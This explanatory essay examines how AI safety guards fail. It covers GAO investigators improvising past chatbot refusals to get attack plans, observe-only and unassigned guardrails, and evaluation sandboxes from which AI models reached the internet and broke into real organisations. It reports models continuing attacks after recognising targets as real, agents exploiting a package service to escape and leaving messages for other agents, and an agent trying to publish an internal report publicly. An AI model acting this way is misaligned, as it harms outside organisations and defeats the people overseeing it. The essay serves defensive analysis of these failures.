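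In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to find out how hard this is for ordinary users. It released the results on 18 November. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms triggered safeguards, such as refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them each time and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours per platform. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable and withheld its prompts and methods.

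Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from NIST, MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each new request on the previous answer. A test that stopped after the prewritten prompts would have given every platform a perfect score.

GAO ran only four tests, one for each model, as FedScoop notes in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The reasoning behind the zero-in-720 bound also gives a lower bound when every test succeeds. If the true success rate were 47%, four successes in four tests would still happen 5% of the time, so the tests can't show that such attempts nearly always succeed, even if we treat the platforms as interchangeable. For any single platform, one success in one test puts the lower bound on the success rate at 5%.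 GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing platforms.

The companies raised other objections. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), Anthropic asked whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO replied that measuring this was outside its scope. OpenAI argued that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added. The output also included inaccurate maps and a wrong date for an event.

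OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the tests and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its policy, yet GAO found that the platform had provided information usable in an attack. Both findings can be right, because harmless-looking answers can together form a plan. A guard that scores each answer separately would miss this, much as a guard that judges one tool call at a time can approve every step of an attack.

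OpenAI also replayed the investigators' requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more of them. This result has not been independently verified, and it is less reassuring than it seems because the replayed requests were fixed. The investigators had written them in response to an older model's answers, and a person talking to the new model would have changed tactics when it refused.

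### What an imperfect guard is still worth

Developers of guards can reply that most people who misuse an AI system are not determined researchers. GAO's tests support this reply, because the prewritten prompts failed everywhere. Someone who copied a known jailbreak from a published study would probably have got nothing. Nasr and colleagues also grant that classifiers are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks, so they are useful as part of a larger defence.

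A guard can also increase the number of attempts an attack takes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average. In the Trajectory Labs test, OpenAI's reviewer raised that number for GPT-5.6 Sol from about five to about 17. The extra attempts cost more money and give the operator more chances to notice. But they protect much less once someone finds an attack that works reliably, because finding it may take days but reusing it takes seconds, and other people can copy it. Requiring more attempts therefore helps most if the operator detects successful attacks and fixes the guard quickly.

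Some dangerous actions have no attacker behind them. Anthropic describes a case where its own agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto Mode blocked the attempt. In the study of 1,053 paid testers, Auto Mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but the difference is large.

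Results from adapted attacks don't predict such accidents well, because an agent that makes a mistake usually isn't searching for actions the guard misses. The distinction is less clear when an agent responds to a block by trying another route, as Claude Code does, because it could eventually find an action that the guard wrongly allows, even without intending to evade the guard. Auto Mode limits these attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

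## Guards that are switched off, only record, or were never connected

Because of a programming mistake, the browser agent skyvern never read its policy engine's decision, so a correct "deny" had no effect. In other products, the code works as its developers intended, but the guard has no effect because of how someone set it up.

### Guards that record violations and let them through

In observe-only mode, a guard checks each call and records whether it would block it, but the harness runs the call anyway. Developers have a good reason to start this way. Suppose the coding agent makes 10,000 calls a day, one of them forbidden, and a new guard wrongly denies 2% of the harmless ones. Blocking immediately would interrupt about 200 legitimate calls a day. Two weeks of recording would show which rules cause the wrong denials, but about 14 forbidden calls would run in that time.

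If nobody ever turns on blocking, 365 forbidden calls run each year. The log is a poor substitute for blocking, even if the guard recognises every forbidden call. It would gain about 201 entries a day, only one of them a real violation, and reviewing them at a minute each would take more than three hours. The developer can still use the log afterwards, for example to find out which photographs to restore from a backup.

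Mend, a software-security company, publishes a library that adds guards to programs that call OpenAI's models. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, as of May 2026, the guards run on every call, but by default the library returns their findings with the response instead of raising an exception. A developer has to pass `suppress_enforcement=False` for a violation to interrupt the program.

This default can defeat a program that appears to handle violations properly, as in this simplified example:

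```
try:
    response = client.create(user_input)     # enforcement suppressed by default
    show(response)
except GuardrailEnforcementTriggered:
    show("Sorry, I can't help with that.")   # never runs
```

A reviewer of this code would see a guard and a plan for handling violations, but the library never raises the exception, so the user sees the response. Mend's design does allow a program to read the findings and withhold the response itself. Misleadingly, the findings include a field called `enforcement_triggered` that is true whenever a guard detects a violation, even if the library has enforced nothing, so a dashboard that counted these as blocks would report some that never happened.

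### Policies that apply to no traffic

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lets customers create guardrails that restrict which models a program can use, filter text or cap spending. Customers create each guardrail in a workspace, which holds a team's members and its API keys, the codes that identify a program to the service. According to OpenRouter's reference documentation as of November 2026, a new guardrail "enforces nothing" until somebody assigns it to keys or members. To restrict everything in the workspace, a customer has to edit the workspace's default guardrail instead.

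This arrangement lets a customer prepare a guardrail before it affects anyone and give different programs different limits. But an administrator who creates a guardrail and sees it in the workspace has protected nothing until they assign it. Coverage can also shrink later without any change to the guardrail. If ten equally busy programs each have a key with the guardrail assigned, it covers all their traffic. If the team then adds five equally busy programs with new keys and doesn't assign the guardrail to them, coverage falls to 67%.

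OpenRouter rejects some incomplete settings. If a customer sets a spending limit without saying how often it resets, the service returns an error, so the customer finds out immediately. An unassigned guardrail is just as incomplete, but the service accepts it, presumably because it can't tell a forgotten guardrail from a draft.

Some OpenRouter settings also do less than their names suggest. `enforce_first_party_harness_models` makes a coding harness list only its own vendor's models, so Claude Code lists only Anthropic's, but OpenRouter still passes on requests that name another company's model. By default, the spending limit doesn't count what customers spend through their own accounts with model companies. Each text filter can block, redact or only flag what it finds, so customers have to check each filter's action to know whether it stops anything.

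### Settings that a later change can remove

A guard that blocks today can go back to only recording when somebody edits a seemingly unrelated part of the program. Suppose a developer using Mend's library passes `suppress_enforcement=False` in every call. A colleague later replaces those calls with one shared function and leaves the argument out. The program still works and its ordinary tests still pass, but the guards have returned to their default of recording without blocking. If the library blocked by default, the guards would still block after the same mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to make refusal the default therefore applies to a guard's settings as well as its verdicts.

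OpenRouter's customers could lose the `enforce_zdr` setting in this way. It restricts requests to services that keep no copy of a customer's prompts. According to its documentation, OpenRouter plans to replace the setting with five narrower ones, one each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and one for all other models. For now, it copies the old setting's value into any of the five that the customer leaves out. After the removal, a script that still sends only `enforce_zdr` might get an error, which somebody would notice. But if OpenRouter ignored the old name, the script would create a guardrail without the restriction.

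In a technical report on one of its own incidents, OpenAI writes that accidental security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from somebody changing a system without realising that security depends on it. It concludes that checking a protection once is not enough.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A fault in the vendor's code can also leave customers unprotected, even when they have switched a policy on, applied it to the right traffic and set it to block. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. Organisations can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label.

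In February 2026, Microsoft confirmed that Copilot Chat had been summarising emails labelled confidential despite data loss prevention (DLP) policies (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). Microsoft's notice to administrators acknowledged that Copilot had "incorrectly processed" the emails (quoted in Willing, *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*). The fault affected emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes it to a code error.

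Most of these were messages that users had written themselves, so the summaries probably revealed little to people who couldn't already read the emails. But the policy failed to keep the emails away from Copilot, which was its purpose.

An administrator who reviewed the policy would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in Microsoft's code. A quick test might also have missed the fault. The reports mention only the two folders, so testing with a labelled email in the inbox may well have produced the correct refusal.

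None of these reports gives the date the fault began, so how long it went undetected is unknown. Underhill dates its discovery to 21 January, 30 days before his article appeared. According to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, customers reported it first. The writer, who manages an organisation that Microsoft listed as affected, had not noticed the problem either.

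### Isolation in tests of AI models

The most serious recent cases come from companies testing their own models. Before release, AI developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it practice targets, often in a "capture-the-flag" exercise, where the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They usually switch off the classifiers that would block hacking in a released product, to measure what the model itself can do. The exercise is then safe only if the model cannot reach real systems from the test machines.

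In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the internet during such tests and broke into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI published a detailed account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report, and Anthropic published one in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The details for Meta and Google come mainly from statements to journalists. All of these tests, except the one in the OpenAI incident in the table, involved Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that runs security tests for AI developers.

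| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What staff believed was in place | Test machines isolated from the internet, with a controlled service for software packages | No internet access | No open internet access | A closed simulation |
| What was in place | The intended isolation, with flaws nobody knew about | Open internet access | Open internet access | Open internet access |
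| First known failure | 8 July, two days after a repair | April | No date published | May |
| Who noticed, and when | OpenAI's security monitoring, 19 July | Anthropic, 23 July, while reviewing old transcripts | Irregular, which told Meta, apparently in late July | Irregular, which told Google in late July |
| Delay in detection | 11 days 12 hours | 84–113 days | Unknown | About 57–91 days |
| What changed | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, new rules for pausing tests | Tests paused; more monitoring and checks on vendors | Irregular cut off internet access; Meta began an investigation | Irregular changed its testing |

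OpenAI published exact times for July. The delays for Anthropic and Google are ranges because those companies gave only the month of the first known incident. They are also minimums, since the connection could have been open before a model used it to break into anything.

The information about changes in the table comes partly from later reports. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later paused external tests of unreleased models for several weeks, according to a report carried by radio station WDEZ. The news site Semafor reported that Irregular now cuts off all internet access for the models it tests.

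### Isolation that was missing from the start

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four runs affected the same organisation, and the other two each affected a different one. In all six, the model had reached the internet through a connection that Anthropic believed did not exist. The company says that checking all possible internet connections before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

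Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have been enough. With six such runs in 141,006, a person who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening one of them. For a 95% chance, the share of transcripts read, *s*, would have to satisfy

(1 − *s*)⁶ = 0.05, which gives *s* ≈ 0.39,

or about 55,000 transcripts. The chance is better if other runs reached the internet without breaking into anything, because those transcripts would also have revealed the connection.

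The affected organisations did not raise the alarm either, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public registry's own security system removed the package after about an hour, but the removal did not lead Anthropic to find the open connection.

#### A rule that existed only in the prompt

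The prompt in Anthropic's tests told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but nothing blocked that access. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. An instruction that no code enforces is the weakest kind of rule, and the statement about internet access was weaker still because it didn't forbid anything.

The false description also undermined the model's own judgement, which might otherwise have served as a second safeguard. The models had been told that they could reach nothing outside the simulation, so they assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 worked out early in its run that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but carried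 on. Only an internal research model stopped because it recognised that its target was real, and it had already broken into a company's application.

Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. That seems plausible, but nobody has published a test of it. Such a statement would still be an instruction, so it wouldn't block a model that misread it, or that ignored it as Opus 4.7 ignored the evidence it had.

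Google gave more weight to its model's judgement. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company said Gemini had stopped itself in each case before doing further damage. Google saw no need to announce the incidents because it believed its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini had already entered systems at three companies before it stopped. Stopping limited the damage after the isolation had failed, and Google's staff didn't learn of that failure until at least late July.

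Google did not publicly confirm the breaches until September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*). Google had told the three affected companies, according to a statement quoted in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*.

#### How one discovery led to the others

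OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. This prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later, and it notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says it informed all the affected AI companies in late July. If Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic, as Anthropic's account implies, it told Meta and Google between 27 and 31 July. The range in Google's column is therefore 57 days (31 May to 27 July) to 91 days (1 May to 31 July).

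None of the published accounts of these three companies' cases describes a routine check that caught the open connection. It might have stayed open longer without OpenAI's unrelated incident. Long delays in finding such a problem would be expected when each company relied on the same evaluator and the test results looked normal.

Meta's case also came to light through Irregular, which notified Meta that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems, according to Gold's (2026) CNN report of 5 August, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular called this "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

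### Isolation that was present and overcome

OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet access, and agents got software packages through an internal service. OpenAI says it had tested and validated this arrangement, but the service had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about, and agents used them to get out. Checking whether a test machine could open a website directly would have exposed the problem in Irregular's tests, but on OpenAI's machines it would have indicated that the isolation was working.

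The breach followed several warnings, and OpenAI's technical report gives enough detail to follow how staff responded to them.

- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the package service during training. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using forbidden internet access and leaving messages for other agents.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
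- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the package service. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it.
- **7 July:** Cyber evaluations resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again, and over the next five days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. The next day, it connected the activity to Hugging Face.

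The alert of 27 June identified a real problem and the right evaluation, but the evaluation continued, so the alert had the same effect as a guard in observe-only mode. The people leading the response in July were not the ones who had known about the agents' messages in May, and they didn't understand how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

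How long detection took therefore depends on where the count starts.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access through the package service, 26 May | OpenAI takes the service offline, 5 July | 40 days |
| Internet access after the repair, 8 July, 00:06 | Security alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
| First confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July, 04:38 | Security alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
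| Security alert, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The repair on 6 July also gave a misleading impression at first. Agents tried three times that day to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, and failed each time. An engineer who repeated those attempts would have concluded that the repair worked. It did block those attempts, but agents got out another way less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

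Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July, it disclosed "catching and containing" the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

#### A monitor that nobody had connected

OpenAI had a second guard that might have caught the breach, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company uses models to read its agents' written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. By July, these monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been at least nine days before the alert that led OpenAI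 to stop the runs.

This estimate is probably optimistic. OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, so the version available in July might have done worse. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June. OpenAI now requires responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also requires monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach.

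Other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products were missing too. In an experiment after the incident, using the production harness and system prompt reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that instructions and ordinary product controls can make a large difference, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the prompt alone. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave some risk in a large evaluation. If the model originally tried to compromise infrastructure in 10% of runs, running each of the evaluation's 898 tasks once would produce about 90 attempts without the reduction and about one with it.

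### What the reports leave unclear

Anthropic, Meta and Irregular describe the open connection as a misconfiguration. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* contrasts it with OpenAI's case, where an agent exploited an unknown vulnerability. This broad distinction is well supported. Meta publicly blamed Irregular for the misconfiguration, but the companies' statements don't identify the wrong setting or the date the connection first opened.

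Anthropic's report attributes the models' internet access to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" in one place and to a misconfiguration in another. These problems would require different remedies. Comparing a machine's settings with the agreed plan would have caught a setup error. That check could have missed a misunderstanding between the companies, because the settings could have matched Irregular's plan while Anthropic's prompt described a different setup.

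Meta's case is even less clear. A source told CNN that some test environments are deliberately given limited internet access to resemble real conditions, and that this case involved a rare "issue in the setup". Meta's model may have got past a misconfigured limit on its internet access, or it may have been on a machine that should have had no access. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the fictional company in Meta's test had the same name as a real company's website. That explains why the model chose that target, but not why it could reach it.

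Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says only that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few interactions. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the post didn't say how many incidents there had been. OpenAI's models were also involved in some of Irregular's tests, separately from the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI likewise attributes that case to a misconfigured testing environment. Anthropic has reported a fourth incident since its July disclosure.

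OpenAI's account is the most detailed, but independent researchers have checked only part of it. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the breach, but not the warnings in May and June or the alert on 19 July, so most of what is known about how OpenAI detected the problem and why it didn't act sooner comes from the company.

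Some other incidents in the same news coverage were not isolation failures. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) distinguishes such failures from tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers. The institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but no escapes from its sandbox. Counting these actions as breakouts would exaggerate how often isolation fails and hide that staff in these tests had correctly understood what the agents could reach.

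## What false confidence does to the people who rely on a guard

If the developer in the running example installs a guard for the coding agent and comes to trust it, they might give the agent access to their whole home folder instead of one project, stop reading its commands and let their backups lapse. If the guard then breaks, the agent can destroy more than if the developer had never installed it. One reason people drop precautions like these is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because you feel protected, like a driver who brakes later after fitting better brakes. Another is automation complacency, which means watching a machine less closely because it usually works.

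Whether the guard does more harm than good depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the share of harms that the guard stops. Let *k* be the factor by which exposure rises once people have the guard, where exposure is the harm that would occur if the guard stopped nothing. Compared with having no guard, harm is multiplied by

*k*(1 − *p*).

If a guard stops a fraction *p* of harms, and the people who rely on it increase their exposure by a factor of *k*, total harm is *k*(1 − *p*) times what it would be with no guard. The guard therefore makes things worse when *k* is above 1/(1 − *p*). A guard that stops 40% of harms makes no difference to total harm at *k* = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. If exposure doubles, harm is 20% higher than with no guard (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

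| Share of harms stopped (*p*) | Break-even *k* | Harm if exposure doubles (no guard = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 |

Two modest changes can push *k* past 1.67. If the developer gives the agent 30% more work and watches it less closely, so that the share of its mistakes that get through rises by 30%, *k* is 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69.

More harm can still be acceptable, because exposure often rises when people get more done. If *k* is 2 because the agent does twice as many tasks, each task causes 40% less harm on average than before. A developer who knows this might accept 20% more total harm for twice the work. But a developer who overestimates the guard may choose too much exposure. Someone who believes it stops 95% of harms might accept ten times the exposure and expect harm to halve. If the guard stops only 40%, harm is six times as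 high as it was at the original exposure with no guard.

A good guard that breaks silently has the same effect. Suppose a guard stops 90% of harms and exposure triples. Harm is 0.3 times its old level while the guard works and three times its old level while it is broken. The developer is worse off than with no guard only if the guard is broken for more than about 95 days a year. A guard can therefore be worth having even if harm is higher while it is broken than it would be with no guard.

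### How much exposure rises

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of *k* for an AI guard. Such a measurement would require giving the guard to some people at random and comparing the risks they took with those everyone else took. Several studies from 2026 measure parts of *k*.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring how a guard affects the people who rely on it. It tested a browser extension in which a second model checks each chatbot answer and flags problems such as overconfidence or invented facts. For one week the extension recorded its flags without showing them to the 45 participants, and for a second week it showed them. In the second week, participants reported doing less of all five checking habits in the survey, such as verifying important information elsewhere. The drops ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 points on a five-point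 scale, and only the largest, in seeking alternative viewpoints, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This could be risk compensation, but the study had no control group, and the two surveys asked about different periods. The chat logs are weak evidence against that explanation. Participants questioned or corrected 10.8% of flagged answers when they could see the flags and 8.7% when they couldn't, a difference small enough to be chance. Two to three weeks after the study, 26 of the 45 said they verified answers from a chatbot without the extension more than they had before the study.

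The answers the extension did not flag are a bigger worry. One participant said the extension made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". In the researchers' own test, the checker and a human labeller agreed only 75% of the time on whether a conversation contained a problem, so a missing flag was weak evidence that an answer was sound. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 users of AI agents and found that even security warnings often increased their trust in the agent, apparently because a system that warns its users seems open with them.

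Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's Auto Mode allow a rough estimate of *k*. Anthropic reports that people on its team and enterprise plans who use Auto Mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). They also give up manual review, which caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the company's study of paid testers. Compared with manual approval, *k* is therefore about 1.25/(1 − 0.136) = 1.45, so Auto Mode reduces harm if it stops more than 31% of dangerous commands. It stopped 89% in the same study, which would cut harm by 84%. If it silently stopped working, harm would be 45% higher than under manual approval.

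These inputs are shaky, because productive developers may be the most likely to adopt Auto Mode, and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of how much damage an agent could do. For some people *k* may be much larger. An engineer named Kai, interviewed in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, usually opens three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. If he ran one session before, his *k* is between 3.5 and 4.6, and the guard has to stop 71–78% of dangerous commands for him to be no worse off than before. He does return to reviewing each step when his work affects other teams, so his exposure rises least in that work.

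Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto Mode sessions. This supports the guard, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The comparison also doesn't account for any rise in the number of sessions. If Auto Mode led people to run more than 2.6 times as many sessions of this kind, the total harm would be higher.

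### Human approval as a guard

Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. That person is a guard and, like any other guard, has a miss rate. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported when it introduced Auto Mode in March. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* drew a similar conclusion from the 93% figure.

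The approval rate alone can't show whether a user reviews prompts carefully. Suppose 1% of prompts are for dangerous commands. A careful user who rejects all of these, along with about 2% of the harmless ones, approves 97% of prompts. A user who rejects 3% of prompts at random has the same approval rate but lets through about 97% of the dangerous commands.

The approval rate also depends on what the agent asks for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 91.7% of the harmless requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones, or 73% overall. If only one request in 1,000 had been unsafe and they had judged each kind the same way, they would have approved 92% overall.

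Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't measure how carefully they read permission prompts.

Planting a dangerous command and counting how many people stop it is a much better test. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, but the drop is consistent with habit. At a 5% block rate, the break-even *k* is only 1.05, so someone who accepts 10% more exposure because they get to approve every step would suffer more harm than if the agent had never asked.

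#### Why people stop reading prompts

People also stop reviewing actions because it is tiresome, even if they feel no safer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Some reports involved both. The paper gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prevents damage.

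Experience seems to make people less likely to review an agent's actions. New Claude Code users let the agent run every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and more experienced users give it more autonomy. Some of that shift may be reasonable, since experienced users know which tasks are safe and the product has improved.

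Better prompts can help, but they take longer to review. Hossain and colleagues showed another group the user's original instructions, the exact action and a short statement of its combined effect with earlier steps. This group approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, less than half the rate with the conventional prompt, and 85.8% of harmless ones. The median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3. At 100 prompts a day, that is 55 minutes of reviewing instead of 27, and people who already find prompts tiresome may not put in the extra time. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts did nearly as well, and the remaining difference could be chance.

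#### Attention over months and minutes

Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

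Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a related study of AI code review, also found a shift in reviewers' behaviour but not the predicted decline in the language of their comments.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote Python programs with an agent that sometimes made planted errors, and automatic checks ran on the code. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. When the checks failed, participants readily identified the faulty code. When the checks passed despite an error, participants left the error unfixed in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.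 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers similarly assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

These results show misplaced confidence, but not that the checks caused it. Nobody in the experiment worked without checks, so participants might have missed just as many errors without them. A visible failure may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before it.

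### Why weak guards stay in place

Organisations get more credit for measures that people can see. Mother Jones' *Bruce Schneier on security theater vs. real security* quotes Schneier's argument that frightened people want something done, and that politicians respond with measures that make them feel safer, whether or not they are safer. His example is the photo-ID check in an office lobby. Similarly, a company whose chatbot has embarrassed it can announce a new guard within days, but has little to show if it quietly removes the chatbot's access to customer records.

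Buyers also struggle to judge how well a guard works. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff describes a typical sale, though he calls his account somewhat speculative. The vendor attacks the customer's model with an automated tool, finds alarming failures, and then offers a guard that supposedly catches almost all of them. The demonstration proves little, because such tools break nearly every model and would also break the vendor's guard. The guard's high score usually comes from a fixed list of prompts, but a customer without its own testers has no other measure of the guard.

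Schulhoff concludes that guards don't work and "likely make you overconfident in your security posture", but he doesn't measure that overconfidence. He also sells training and red-teaming, so he benefits if customers lose faith in guards. His criticism is about deliberate attacks, but a guard that fails against those can still stop an agent's honest mistakes.

Experience is slow to correct false confidence, because a prevented harm leaves nothing to notice. Suppose a company with no guard would have one serious incident every five years on average, which gives it an 82% chance of getting through a year without one. A guard that stops half of all incidents raises that chance to 90%, so a quiet year is almost no evidence that the guard works. Even with no guard, the company would have a 5% chance of going about 15 years without an incident. Users, however, complain about every wrong denial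 on the day it happens, which gives the team running the guard a reason to loosen it.

### Red-teaming and open classifiers

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before somebody else does. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed AI companies' exercises and the research literature, and found open questions about what the term means and what role the practice could play in regulation. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater". They accepted that companies might use it effectively in private, alongside other methods, and proposed questions to guide future exercises.

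The *k*(1 − *p*) calculation supports their concern. A red-team exercise stops no harm until somebody acts on its findings, so *p* is zero until then, and any extra risk people take because "the system has been red-teamed" increases harm.

Practice has changed since then, though not everywhere. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red-teaming and described attacking whole products instead of testing models alone. Six months later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found the field too narrowly focused on technical flaws in models. Apollo Research's 2026 work on Auto Mode is an example of a useful exercise. After Anthropic strengthened the guard, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The guard caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed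 about 2% of those it had previously caught.

A similar dispute followed OpenAI's release of two safety classifiers in October 2025. The gpt-oss-safeguard models read a policy written in ordinary language and judge whether a text complies with it. According to *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI said that companies could now change a safety policy by editing a document instead of retraining a classifier, and that it had released the tools for everyone's good. OpenAI also published the models' weights, the internal settings that determine how they respond.

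Some security experts told Nolan that this could give companies a false sense of security. Attackers can download the weights and search for prompts that fool the classifier, and David Krueger of the research institute Mila said publication would help attackers as well as defenders. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that publication might cause short-term harm but expected stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of Oxford University argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway, but that the classifiers are still useful against everyone else.

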